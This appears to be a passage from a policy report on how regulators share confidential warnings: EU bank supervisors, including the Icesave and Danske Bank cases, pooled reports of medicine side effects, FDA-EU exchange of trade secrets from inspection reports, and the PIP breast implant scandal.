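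In *Baumeister*, the Court interpreted a 2004 directive on investment services, and the banking rules are not identical. Smits and Badenhoop (2019), in *Towards a Single Standard of Professional Secrecy for Financial Sector Supervisory Authorities*, compared the secrecy rules for banks, investment firms and insurers and found similar wording but differences in substance. For instance, only the rules for investment firms make an exception for national tax law. They proposed a single regulation for all three sectors, but also thought the Court already treated secrecy in much the same way across them. The *Baumeister* test therefore probably applies to banks as well.

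The EBA's checklist for foreign regimes describes confidential information more broadly than the Court does. Its description covers anything staff receive in their work that is neither public nor in summary form, and does not mention harm. An official who works from it will treat more information as secret than the Court requires.

The ruling only slightly helps a supervisor who has a warning to pass on. If a fact is not confidential, the supervisor needs no gateway and can tell an authority that is not on any list of recipients. But facts worth warning about usually embarrass somebody or cost them money, so they are likely to be confidential, and a warning that has to wait five years is useless. The Court also left member states free to protect the entire file, and it did not change originator control.

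### Landsbanki's foreign savers

Iceland's three largest banks failed within days of each other in October 2008. One of them, Landsbanki, had collected savings online under the name Icesave, through branches in Britain from 2006 and the Netherlands from May 2008. It could open these branches under EU banking law, which Iceland applies as a member of the European Economic Area, although it is not in the EU. Because they were branches, Iceland's supervisor, the FME, was responsible for Landsbanki's solvency, and the host supervisors had limited powers, mainly over liquidity. When the bank failed, it owed British savers about £4.5 billion and Dutch savers about €1.7 billion.

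The law permitted a warning and required home and host supervisors to share information that would help them supervise such branches, particularly about liquidity and solvency. But the Icelandic authorities had strong reasons to keep quiet. The banks' assets were roughly ten times the country's annual output, so the state could not have rescued them. Landsbanki badly needed the foreign currency that Icesave brought in. A frank warning might have led the British and Dutch supervisors to restrict new deposits, and if it had leaked, existing savers would have rushed to withdraw their money.

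Iceland's parliament set up a Special Investigation Commission after the crash. It reported in 2010 that the central bank's governors had privately warned ministers in February 2008 that the banks were in grave danger. In May 2008 the central bank published a report describing the financial system as broadly sound.

Nout Wellink, president of the Dutch central bank, told a parliamentary inquiry in 2010 that Icelandic supervisors had lied about Landsbanki's condition. The inquiry was also examining his own supervision, which gave him a motive to blame the Icelandic supervisors. The FME may also have known less than he assumed. The commission found that the FME lacked the staff and the firmness to supervise banks that had grown so fast.

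The British authorities already largely understood the danger. In April 2008 Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to his Icelandic counterpart that Iceland's banking system needed to shrink. The British regulator then spent months pressing Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary, which it would have supervised, but the bank collapsed before this happened. If the Icelandic authorities had been more candid, the British might have acted faster. Candour would probably also have helped the Dutch, who let in a new and fast-growing branch five months before the collapse. But neither country's authorities could have taken control of Landsbanki, however much they knew.

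### Why supervisors withhold bad news

Economists explain why supervisors withhold information by asking who gains and loses when they share it. Suppose a bank is in trouble. Its owners and most of its staff are in the home country, but most of its depositors are customers of a subsidiary abroad. The home supervisor can let the bank carry on and hope it recovers. The chances and amounts below are invented.

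| If the bank carries on | Chance | Both countries | Home country | Host country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It recovers | 30% | +€100m | +€90m | +€10m |
| It sinks further | 70% | −€100m | −€30m | −€70m |
| Average result | | −€40m | +€6m | −€46m |

Closing the bank at once is clearly better for the two countries together. But the home country gains €6 million on average by waiting, because most of the losses would fall abroad. If its supervisor told the host the truth, the host would probably stop the subsidiary from sending money to the parent, and the chance of recovery would disappear. A home supervisor that puts its own country first will therefore keep quiet, even though no law requires it to.

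Cornelia Holthausen and Thomas Rønde worked out a more general version in *Cooperation in International Banking Supervision* (2004). In their model, supervisors in two countries hold different information about a multinational bank, and each cares only about its own country. They communicate through what game theory calls cheap talk, messages that have no direct consequences for the sender and that the recipient cannot check. If one supervisor is known to exaggerate, the other discounts whatever it hears, and only rough messages such as "fairly good" or "bad" remain believable. Holthausen and Rønde showed that the result improves as the supervisors' interests get closer, but that they always close the bank at the right moment only if their interests coincide perfectly. They also found that a bank can spread its investments across countries to help it avoid closure.

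Katia D'Hulster of the World Bank applied similar reasoning to everyday dealings between home and host supervisors in a 2011 working paper on their conflicting incentives. Supervisors can easily share information while a bank is healthy, but their interests diverge as it weakens, which is when the host most needs the information. The problem is worst when a subsidiary is a small part of the group but a large part of the host country's banking system, because the home supervisor then has little reason to worry about a bank that matters greatly to the host.

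Supervisors do have a reason to share bad news. They deal with each other for decades, and the home supervisor in one college is often a host in another, so one that hides bad news will find its colleagues less forthcoming next time. This probably keeps routine exchanges honest, but it restrains officials only weakly when their country's largest bank is about to fail and they care much more about the next week than the next decade.

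*The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (2023), by Thorsten Beck, Consuelo Silva-Buston and Wolf Wagner, compares pairs of countries that had supervisory cooperation agreements with pairs that did not. It covers 93 countries, which make 4,278 possible pairs. Cooperation was more likely where a bank failure in one country would do more damage in the other, and less likely where the two countries differed more. This fits the theory, but it makes the benefit of an agreement hard to measure. Countries that sign one already have more reason to be open with each other, so good relations afterwards do not prove that the agreement caused them. An agreement also does not show what a supervisor would disclose about a failing bank.

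If host supervisors have little reason to believe what the home supervisor tells them, a wider legal gateway for sharing information will not solve the problem, because it allows more messages without making them more believable. Raw data and joint inspections should help more, since the host can then check the bank's condition itself. A college for AI developers will have the same problem if the home country of a leading company chairs it.

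### Money laundering and Danske Bank

Supervisors of the same bank can also have different jobs. A prudential supervisor checks that a bank is financially sound, while an anti-money-laundering supervisor checks that it knows its customers and reports suspicious payments. Some countries give both jobs to one authority and others divide them. The ECB has only the prudential job, so its staff need to tell a national authority when they come across signs of money laundering.

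Before 2018, Article 56 did not name anti-money-laundering supervisors as recipients of confidential information, so a prudential supervisor had to fit them under another entry or rely on national law. An EU directive of May 2018 added them to the list. It also required the ECB and the national anti-money-laundering authorities to agree by 10 January 2019 on how to exchange information, and they signed an agreement that day. The agreement sets out how each side can request or volunteer information. Another directive in 2019 added financial intelligence units, the bodies that receive banks' reports of suspicious payments, and obliged all these authorities to cooperate closely.

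Danske Bank's Estonian branch is a poor example of why the reform was necessary, though people often cite it. Danske, Denmark's largest bank, bought an Estonian bank in 2007 and turned it into a branch. In September 2018, lawyers working for Danske reported that about €200 billion had flowed through the accounts of the branch's foreign customers between 2007 and 2015, and that much of it was suspicious. The Danish supervisor was responsible for Danske as a whole, and the Estonian supervisor for the branch's compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. Each did both prudential and anti-money-laundering supervision in its own country, so neither needed a gateway to a separate anti-money-laundering authority there.

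Supervisors did share information across the border. Russia's central bank warned the Danish supervisor about the Estonian bank's customers in 2007, and the Estonian supervisor raised concerns with the Danes in 2012 and 2013. The Danish supervisor took these concerns to Danske and accepted the bank's assurances, much as the Federal Reserve had accepted First American's. In 2014 Estonian inspectors found serious and systematic violations, and Danske then took more than a year to wind the business down.

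Each supervisor later said the other was mainly responsible. In 2019 the EBA began investigating whether they had breached EU law. The investigators proposed a finding that they had, but the EBA's board rejected it. The board's voting members are the heads of national supervisors, who had an obvious interest in not creating a precedent. The vote gives little reason to expect that supervisors will hold each other to account for failing to act.

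The 2018 reform still closed a gap, mainly for the ECB. It would have done little about Danske, where the authorities had the warnings but were slow to act on them.

### How well colleges perform

The EBA's *Supervisory convergence* (2026) is the latest assessment. In 2025 its staff followed six banking colleges closely and attended nine of their meetings. They judged cooperation good overall and found that members discussed early-warning signs such as worsening loans. But the home supervisor sometimes led most of the discussion, and host supervisors could have contributed more. Some papers arrived shortly before the meetings. Members mostly discussed each banking group company by company, which makes it easier to miss a problem that shows up only in the group as a whole.

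The EBA's *Supervisory convergence* (2025) describes a self-assessment that all the colleges carried out in 2023. The annual cycle worked well, but members could have been better at sharing early-warning signs, potential risks and vulnerabilities. The EBA asked eight colleges for plans to improve. Five produced them, and the other three did not because their banking groups were restructuring.

These assessments probably overstate how openly college members share information. The EBA can see whether members send papers and speak up, but it cannot see what they know and leave out. Members also know that the EBA is in the room. But the EBA chose the six colleges partly because it expected some of them to need improvement, so others may work better. A stronger test would compare what each supervisor knew before a bank failed with what it had told the others.

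Members of the anti-money-laundering colleges are better at sharing information than at acting on it together. Prudential supervisors took part in about 71 per cent of the colleges, and the EBA found that most members of the nine colleges it observed were sharing useful information. But only 19 per cent of all the colleges had agreed on a common approach or joint action. In one college, the members identified a shared problem and agreed on a response, but it proved insufficient. They did not discuss stronger measures, and the problem remained unresolved.

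Among EU bank supervisors, the law now rarely explains why a warning fails. It still excludes foreign authorities that nobody has assessed, and before 2018 it discouraged warnings to separate anti-money-laundering authorities. Bank supervisors are also less likely than supervisors in most fields to lack information, because they can demand documents and send inspectors, though a bank can still mislead them, as Danske did with its assurances. More often, a warning fails because a supervisor that was free to speak stayed silent, or because one that received the warning did not act. Iceland is the best example of silence, though it is unclear how much the FME knew. The evidence for inaction is stronger, and comes from both the Danske affair and the recent record of the anti-money-laundering colleges.

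## Pooling reports of side effects from medicines

Medicines regulators routinely send the side-effect reports they receive, even those that look harmless, to shared databases. They have much less choice about what to share than members of a banking college, who decide what to tell each other about a troubled bank. Sharing these reports is part of pharmacovigilance, which means watching for harm from medicines already in use. Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare reactions. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a one in four chance of including a single case.

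### Thalidomide and the WHO programme

In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries later gave pregnant women for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom had missing or malformed limbs. Few doctors saw more than a handful of cases, and most countries had no authority that collected their reports of suspected side effects. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked the malformations to the drug. Grünenthal withdrew it from the West German market that November, but it stayed on sale in Canada until March 1962 and in Japan until September.

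The delay arose because authorities mostly lacked the information and had no routine way to alert each other when they got it. Secrecy law had little to do with it. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) started its Programme for International Drug Monitoring, in which ten countries agreed to pool their reports. The pool is now called VigiBase.

Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish non-profit foundation, has run the programme since 1978 under an agreement between WHO and the Swedish government. By its count, the programme has more than 180 member countries and regions. Each member country sets up a national centre, which must regularly send in its reports. The database held over 40 million reports by the end of 2024, according to a published profile, *VigiBase*.

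The EU has its own pool, EudraVigilance, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs on behalf of Europe's medicines regulators. It holds more than 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Reports outnumber cases because each follow-up counts as another report. EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports on marketed medicines in 2025. Its total overlaps with VigiBase's because reports from Europe go into both.

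### From the doctor to the pool

Suppose a patient in Lisbon starts taking a new arthritis drug and his liver fails three weeks later. His doctor suspects the drug but can't prove it was responsible. A suspicion is enough for a report, and anyone can send one to the national authority or to the company that sells the medicine (Bahri 2025, *Pharmacovigilance*).

The doctor reports to the Portuguese authority. The authority must forward the report to EudraVigilance within 15 days because liver failure is serious. It would have 90 days for a minor reaction. If the doctor had told the company instead, the company would have faced the same deadlines, and EudraVigilance could have sent a copy back to Portugal.

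The report follows an international format with 272 fields, not counting technical headers. They cover the patient, the reaction, the drugs, test results and the doctor's account of what happened. Staff code the reaction using a shared medical dictionary, so a computer counts "liver failure" and "insuficiência hepática" as the same reaction.

Before the report enters EudraVigilance, the sender removes details that aren't needed to detect risks, spot duplicates or process the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, recommended a common policy on this after auditing the database in 2023. In *EudraVigilance*, Postigo (2024) presented EMA's proposal to remove the doctor's name, workplace and telephone number, the patient's medical record numbers, and the name and address of the person sending the report.

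The final rules, published in July 2025, cover 24 fields, two fewer than the proposal. According to EMA's *Considerations on the international transfer of personal (health) data in ICSRs/SUSARs* (2026), senders mask 13 fields with a marker showing that information is withheld, and leave the other 11 blank because the format has no such marker for them. The proposal did not remove the patient's initials or date of birth, presumably because these help staff recognise two reports about the same person.

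EMA has regularly sent European reports to VigiBase since 2017, as EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* describes. The VigiBase copy of the Lisbon report would include the patient's age and sex, the country, the coded reaction with its dates, and nearly all the report's information about the drug. It would lack his initials, date of birth, weight, medical history and test results, as well as the doctor's narrative. A national centre in Kenya or Brazil could find the case by searching VigiBase for liver failure linked to the drug.

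### Who may see what

EU law gives EMA, the European Commission and the member states' medicines regulators full access to EudraVigilance. It also requires EMA to pass reports from the EU to WHO promptly, whereas most gateways in banking law only permit sharing.

Other recipients get less data. The *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data* (2025) specifies which fields each group may see. The table gives the totals and the parts of a side-effect report where the differences matter most.

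| Part of the report | European regulators | Companies | WHO and regulators elsewhere | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 96 | 87 | 16 | 4 |
| Test results | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Drugs | 76 | 72 | 71 | 23 |
| Narrative and comments | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All fields | 272 | 230 | 134 | 53 |

The company column shows the most that a company can see in other people's reports on its medicines. To read the narratives, it must have a specific reason, such as checking a suspected risk, and sign a confidentiality undertaking. Unless it meets both conditions, it sees 228 fields. It can see every field in reports it submitted itself. Academic researchers in the European Economic Area (EEA) can also apply for an extended set of fields, but they may not pass the data on.

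A regulator outside the EEA has to ask EMA for reports, typically while investigating a particular medicine. EMA sends them to a named contact if EU rules on transferring personal data abroad allow it.

Anyone can search a public website for individual reports that doctors and patients sent in spontaneously. The site gives the patient's age group instead of an exact age. It also lists the sender of the Lisbon report only as an EEA regulator, because naming the Portuguese authority would reveal the country. VigiBase's public website, VigiAccess, shows only totals.

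### What pooling adds

If Portugal searched only its own reports for dangerous drugs, it might find a rare reaction only once. To judge whether a single report suggests a link between a drug and a reaction, analysts compare the observed number of reports, O, with E, the number they would expect if the two were unrelated.

Suppose the national database contains 10,000 reports, of which 100 name the arthritis drug and 20 mention liver failure. If the two were unrelated, about 100 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.2 reports would mention both. One report mentions both, which is five times the expected number, but a single report could easily be a coincidence.

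Uppsala's standard measure is the information component, or IC:

IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

An IC of zero means that the number of reports is what chance would predict, and each additional point means that the ratio of actual to expected reports roughly doubles. Adding 0.5 to both numbers pulls the result towards zero when there are few reports. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, a study of a rare reaction to antipsychotic drugs, uses a formula of the same form to look for drug interactions. It explains that adding 0.5 is enough to stop one or two reports from standing out.

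Analysts then calculate the lower end of a 95 per cent interval around the IC. If even this lower bound is above zero, they treat the combination as a signal, meaning a possible risk that deserves investigation. A good approximation is:

Lower bound ≈ IC − 3.3(O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For Portugal alone, the IC is log₂(1.5 / 0.7), or about 1.1. The two deductions are about 2.7 and 1.1, so the lower bound is about −2.7 and Portuguese analysts see no signal. Suppose other countries have identical figures and pool their reports.

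| Countries in the pool | O | E | IC | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | −2.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.47 | −1.12 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.67 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.79 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.87 | +0.31 |

The observed number is five times the expected number in every row. Pooling makes coincidence a less plausible explanation without making the drug look more dangerous. Five countries that kept their reports to themselves would each miss the signal that appears in their combined reports. The exact calculation, which uses a gamma distribution, gives almost the same lower bounds, −2.70 for one country and +0.35 for five.

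Real countries differ more than this in the medicines they use and in what their doctors report, so pooling can create false signals or hide real ones. Researchers therefore often require more than one test. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*, for example, classed a signal as high-confidence only if four statistical methods agreed, and checked the results against both American reports and VigiAccess. A doctor still has to read the cases, because the formula cannot show whether the Lisbon patient also had hepatitis.

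### What data protection costs

Data protection law affects most of a case report. Postigo's presentation lists 209 of 282 fields, a count that includes technical ones, as potentially identifying. Country, age, sex, drug and reaction are among them, because someone could combine them to identify the patient. The law still covers a report that replaces the patient's name with a code if anyone could still trace the patient with additional information.

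The worry that a report could identify a patient is reasonable when the patient lives in a small town and has a rare disease. In 2022 EMA learned that some companies had downloaded full narratives from EudraVigilance and sent them to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without removing personal details. The narratives ended up on public American websites for vaccine reports.

That November the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed European patients' narratives, medical histories and other free text from the sites. EMA's *International transfer of personal (health) data in ICSRs originating from EudraVigilance* (2022) then required companies sending reports abroad from EudraVigilance to leave out narratives and free-text comments and replace the country with "EU". If a brand name would reveal the country, they could give only the active ingredient.

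American reviewers who get a European report by this route therefore receive mostly codes, without the doctor's account of what happened. Removing the brand name could also make it harder to trace a fault in one manufacturer's version of a drug. VigiBase receives even less about the patient. For the liver case, it lacks the blood tests that might point to a virus and the medical history that might point to alcohol. Under EMA's rules, a foreign regulator can sometimes get more of a European report from the manufacturer than from EMA, because companies may send coded medical histories and test results that EMA leaves out.

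Removing identities also makes duplicates harder to find. A doctor, a pharmacist and a company may all report the same patient. EudraVigilance links such reports to a single master case, but a recipient who doesn't get the patient's initials, birth date or precise country has less information for matching them. Companies must also withhold the worldwide case number if the foreign authority would publish it alongside details that could identify someone.

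Duplicates matter most when there are few reports. If two of the five reports in the pooled example described the same patient, the correct observed number would be four. With E still at about 1, the lower bound would fall to roughly −0.2 and the signal would disappear. Nobody seems to have measured how often masking has hidden a signal or undetected duplicates have created a false one.

The law therefore restricts the details but not the warning. EU data protection law also allows exceptional transfers for important reasons of public interest. Data protection authorities read that exception narrowly, so it probably wouldn't support daily transfers of full narratives, though it might cover one urgent case. A European regulator could more simply read the full report and tell its foreign counterpart whether the drug still looks like the probable cause. This takes staff time and works only if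 the counterpart already knows which cases to ask about.

### Why the pool works, and where it fails

An early agreement on a format lets a computer compare reports from Portugal and Japan without anyone negotiating over each one. A similar pool for AI incidents would also need an agreed format.

The legal duty to report matters at least as much. A bank supervisor may keep quiet to protect a national champion, but a European medicines regulator has to forward a report about a domestic company's drug on the same terms as any other. Officials can still miss reporting deadlines, and in December 2025 EMA began automatically notifying senders, including national authorities, about how well they were meeting them.

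Companies also have little commercial reason to keep a case report secret. It shows that somebody took a drug and fell ill, which may embarrass the manufacturer but won't help a competitor copy the product. Inspection reports on drug factories contain far more trade secrets, and regulators find them harder to share.

European regulators act on the reports they collect. In 2025 EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the EU's expert committee on medicine safety assessed 60 confirmed ones. The evidence for about 85 per cent of the confirmed signals included EudraVigilance data. It could also include published studies, so those risks may not have first come to light through EudraVigilance.

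The largest gap in the pools is the side effects that doctors and patients never report. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that reporting systems typically missed about 94 per cent of adverse reactions. At that rate, the five liver reports would represent more than 80 patients. The share of reactions that people report varies between drugs and can rise suddenly after news coverage, so an increase in reports may only mean that people are paying more attention. The pools also do not record how many people took each drug, so nobody can calculate a patient's risk from the reports alone.

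Many reports are also incomplete, and a regulator cannot share a test result that the doctor never wrote down. Rich countries supply most of the reports in VigiBase, while many African countries joined late and still send few. A dangerous reaction to a malaria drug could therefore go unnoticed for longer than the same reaction to an arthritis drug, even if every country shared every report it had.

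## Trade secrets in drug inspection reports: the United States and the European Union

From 2003 to 2017, EMA and the European Commission sent the FDA complete inspection reports on drug factories. The FDA removed trade secrets from the reports it sent back unless the company concerned let it share them, according to *FDA, EMA Agree to Expanded Sharing of Inspection Information* (FDAnews, 2017).

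### What the FDA removed

Inspectors visit drug factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, the rules meant to ensure that every batch of a medicine is safe and contains what it should. A competitor could learn a lot from the inspectors' report, which typically describes the buildings, equipment, production steps and company records, along with the faults they found and what the managers promised to do about them.

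Suppose FDA inspectors find metal particles in vials at an American plant and trace them to a filling machine that operators run too fast. After the FDA removes the manufacturing details from the report, a European reader might still learn that the company ignored particles in its vials, but not which machine shed them or how fast it ran. The reader could not tell whether the same fault affects vials sold in Europe.

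Schwartz (2017) wrote in *Another Brick in the Wall* that such reports had been of "limited utility" to Europeans deciding whether to act against an American plant. The FDA acknowledges in its answers to common questions that the two sides sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record.

The FDA's removal of passages from inspection reports probably did more to waste inspectors' time than to harm patients. The FDA could still tell Europeans that a plant had failed, and it publishes many of its warning letters, the formal notices it sends to firms that break the rules. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a removed passage led to a patient being harmed.

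### The law before 2012

Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to reveal a trade secret about a method or process that officials obtained under the Act. A first offence is punishable by up to a year in prison. The section has exceptions for the FDA's parent department, the courts and Congress, but none for foreign regulators. The US Trade Secrets Act adds a separate penalty.

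The FDA's own rules created a second obstacle. According to the Federal Register (1995), the US government's official journal, the rules treated foreign officials as members of the public, and the FDA had to make anything it disclosed to one member of the public available to everyone. Without an exception, a report that the FDA sent to a regulator in London would also have been available to the factory's competitors.

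*Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), section 20.89 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the exceptions. Since 1993 the FDA has been able to give foreign regulators confidential commercial information, such as sales figures or the names of suppliers, without making it public. The foreign regulator must first show in writing that it has the authority to protect the information, and promise not to disclose it unless the company agrees or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. The FDA must also have the company's consent or decide that sharing would serve public health.

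Trade secrets about manufacturing were subject to stricter rules. The FDA could share them only if the company agreed in writing, or if a visiting foreign scientist read them on the FDA's premises as part of a joint review or training. A company that has just failed an inspection has little reason to agree. In the FDA's template for the consent letter, the *Model Owner's Authorization*, the company names the recipient and the purpose, and agrees not to hold the FDA responsible for any resulting injury.

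### Certifying that a recipient can keep secrets

Congress created a gateway for trade secrets in July 2012, in section 710 of the FDA Safety and Innovation Act. (People sometimes confuse it with section 712, which lets the FDA recognise foreign inspections.) The gateway is now section 379(c) of title 21 of the U.S. Code, and it sets three conditions for sharing an inspection report in full:

1. The FDA must certify that the foreign government has the authority to protect trade secrets and has demonstrated that it can. Only the Commissioner, who heads the FDA, may take this decision.
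2. The foreign government must promise in writing to keep the information secret until the company agrees to its release or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.
3. The foreign government must have the power to obtain the information in some other way, and must use it only for civil regulatory purposes.

The rules are stricter for trade secrets that do not come from an inspection. The FDA may share them only during an investigation or to alert a foreign government that it may need to investigate, and only if a drug has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

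The 2012 Act also lets the FDA refuse freedom of information requests for certain drug information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, including inspection findings. This protection lasts for the period set in the written agreement, or at most 36 months if the agreement sets none. Ordinary exemptions, including the one for trade secrets, still apply after that. The FDA cannot use the protection to withhold information from Congress or defy a court order.

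The FDA then took five years to certify the EU bodies, and seems never to have explained the delay. Schwartz presumed that it was unwilling or unable to do so sooner. The FDA may have doubted that EMA could keep information confidential, because EU law gives the public a right to request EMA's documents. In 2013 two drug companies, AbbVie and InterMune, went to court to stop EMA from releasing their clinical reports.

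The two sides may also have been in no hurry. Complete reports are most useful to a regulator that can rely on them instead of sending its own inspectors, and the two sides were not ready for that. They had agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections, but never fully carried out the agreement, according to Tablets & Capsules, a trade magazine. The FDA began observing audits of European inspectorates only in 2014. The two sides signed a revised agreement in March 2017, and the certification followed in August.

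That timing favours the second explanation. If it is right, until 2012 American law stopped the FDA from sending complete reports without the company's consent, and after that the main obstacle was how slowly the FDA acted.

### The commitment of August 2017

The new arrangement was a pair of confidentiality commitments between the FDA and two EU bodies, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Commission's health department. EMA announced it on 23 August 2017 in *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections*. The FDA has published what the EU bodies promised.

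European regulators may use trade secrets from an inspection only for civil and administrative regulation. For instance, they could rely on a report to suspend a factory's licence, but could not give it to a prosecutor as evidence for a criminal trial.

The EU bodies could not promise complete secrecy, because Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public access to their documents. They promised instead to rely in good faith on any appropriate exception, such as those for commercial interests and inspections. The Court of Justice decides what the exceptions cover, so the FDA certified the EU bodies knowing that a court could order them to publish a report. If a court or parliament demands a report, the EU bodies must try to tell the FDA promptly and to keep the contents from the public.

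The EU bodies need not use those exceptions to refuse a request during an emergency that the US government has declared. A European declaration does not have this effect. This restriction has a limited effect because the clause concerns publication. A regulator that reads about contaminated vials in a report can stop imports without publishing it.

The FDA has a mild form of originator control over the trade secrets it shares with EMA. EMA may pass them to a national regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same information. EMA must mark them as trade secrets and promptly tell the FDA that it has shared them, but it does not need the FDA's permission each time.

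EMA coordinates inspections, but national regulators carry them out under their own countries' laws on secrecy and public access. Certifying EMA did not establish whether Ireland's regulator, for example, could refuse a journalist's request for a report. The FDA therefore had to sign a separate commitment with each EU country before sending its regulator complete reports, as it told Brennan (2017) in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*.

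The British and Irish regulators signed almost identical promises in the second half of 2017, which appear in the FDA's *The United Kingdom Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency* and *The Ireland Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA)*. Each regulator certified that it had the authority to protect the information, without EMA's qualification about public access, and promised to protect FDA information that it received through EMA.

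These commitments permit sharing but do not require it, and the parties did not intend to create legal rights or obligations. The FDA may supply trade secrets at its discretion when a European authority asks for them, so a European regulator must already know enough about a factory to ask for the report. The FDA made its own promises about European information in a parallel document, which also allows the EU bodies to share without requiring them to.

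### What complete reports made possible

The EU and the United States began recognising each other's inspections on 1 November 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had accepted the inspectorates of every member state. The FDA now describes duplicate inspections as the exception. The FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA)* lists similar agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Relying on foreign inspections is safer when the reports are complete, because a regulator can check how the inspector reached a verdict.

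The arrangement became much more important in March 2020, when the pandemic led the FDA to stop most inspections. The agency turned to reports from trusted foreign regulators, among other substitutes, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The gap was large because by 2015 the FDA was inspecting more factories abroad than at home. In September 2023, about 58 per cent of the manufacturers registered to supply the American market were overseas.

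The FDA still uses foreign reports in place of some inspections, but the GAO also found that the FDA has been losing investigators faster than it can hire them. It is hard to say how many inspections the sharing has saved, because the FDA has dropped some visits that would have been duplicates and others that it lacks the staff to make.

In October 2025 EMA announced that European regulators can also choose to rely on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States when they assess applications for human medicines, according to GaBI Online's *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* (2026). For example, they could accept an FDA inspection in India instead of sending a team there.

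No leak of a shared inspection report seems to have become public. In late 2020, hackers stole documents about COVID-19 vaccines from EMA, and some of the documents later appeared online, but the FDA did not end the arrangement.

*Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023) sets out the FDA's procedure for leaks. A foreign regulator must report a suspected leak within a day of discovering it. FDA staff then decide whether to stop sharing, ask whoever received the information to destroy or return it, and make sure the company is told. They can also propose ending the confidentiality commitment. FDA employees who disclose information improperly risk prosecution, and the company may sue them and the FDA for damages.

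### PIP's breast implants

Even a warning that is not secret can fail to reach a foreign regulator. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants filled with salt water or silicone gel. In March 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency, Afssaps, discovered that the gel was not the one PIP had declared. *Rapport d'information* (Cazeau, 2012), the report of a French Senate inquiry, estimates that at least 400,000 women around the world were actual or potential victims.

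The FDA had inspected PIP's factory ten years earlier, in May 2000, when PIP was seeking approval for the saltwater implants it sold in the United States. An advisory panel had already recommended unanimously that the FDA reject them. On 22 June the FDA sent PIP a warning letter. The Reuters journalist Anna Yukhananov reported that the letter criticised PIP for not investigating why implants deflated and for not telling the FDA about more than 120 complaints from France and elsewhere. The FDA had sent PIP its first warning letter in 1996, after finding faults of the most serious kind.

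Probably nobody sent the 2000 letter to the French health authorities. They "knew nothing" of it at the time, according to Afssaps' *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012). Afssaps wrote this review of its own conduct with the health ministry and relied entirely on archives, so it is good evidence only that nobody had filed a copy. Cazeau found no sign that anyone had told the French about the panel's recommendation or the FDA's correspondence with PIP. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that an FDA spokeswoman said the letter had been public in 2000 but could not confirm whether the FDA had shared anything with France.

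The French had other reasons to suspect PIP. In August 1996 anonymous letters accused it of hiding incidents and recalls. Officials at the health ministry ordered an investigation, informed a prosecutor and briefly suspended one of the saltwater implants. In January 1997 they wrote to the FDA to ask whether that implant was approved in the United States. Afssaps records no reply in its chronology. Because the question was about approval, the FDA could have answered it correctly without mentioning its first warning letter.

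The second letter would have been useful almost at once, because in 2000 Afssaps was deciding which companies could sell silicone implants in France again after a long suspension. That October PIP told the agency that complaints had been very rare since 1995 and that 96 per cent of users were satisfied. An official who had read the FDA's letter would have had good reason to question those figures, even though the letter concerned saltwater implants. In December Afssaps kept PIP's silicone implants off the market because it wanted more data on leakage and on how the body tolerates the gel. It let them back in April 2001, after PIP sent test results.

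The letter would not have exposed the fraud, however, because it did not concern the gel. Afssaps did its own inspection of the factory in June 2001 and did not uncover the fraud. It did find a batch in which PIP had mixed the gel's two components in the wrong proportions, and ordered that batch withdrawn. The official review concluded that even a surprise inspection might have missed such an elaborate deception, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The letter might still have led the agency to inspect again sooner, since Afssaps describes inspections in 2001 and 2010 but none in between.

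The FDA had already made the letter public, so no secrecy law stopped it from sending the letter to France or stopped Afssaps from looking for it. The FDA could also have shared much of what it had not published. How a company handles complaints is not a manufacturing secret, so section 20.89 would have allowed the FDA to share its findings on complaint handling once the French had promised in writing to protect them. But the FDA had no duty to do so. Afssaps told Reuters that the FDA did not have to inform it unless there was a health risk.

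Australian inspectors found three major faults at PIP's factory in 2003, and Cazeau thought authorities in other countries probably never heard about them. TÜV Rheinland, the German company that certified PIP's implants for the European market, sent its audit reports to PIP, but EU law did not require it to send them to regulators automatically. No one told TÜV Rheinland how many implants had ruptured.

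Afssaps received nine reports of ruptures from surgeons in 2001, and the number rose sharply in 2008. In April 2009 its scientific council nevertheless judged that the rate of incidents was broadly stable, given rising sales. The council had combined all brands of silicone implant, which can easily hide one bad manufacturer among several good ones. Afssaps already had the data to look at PIP separately.

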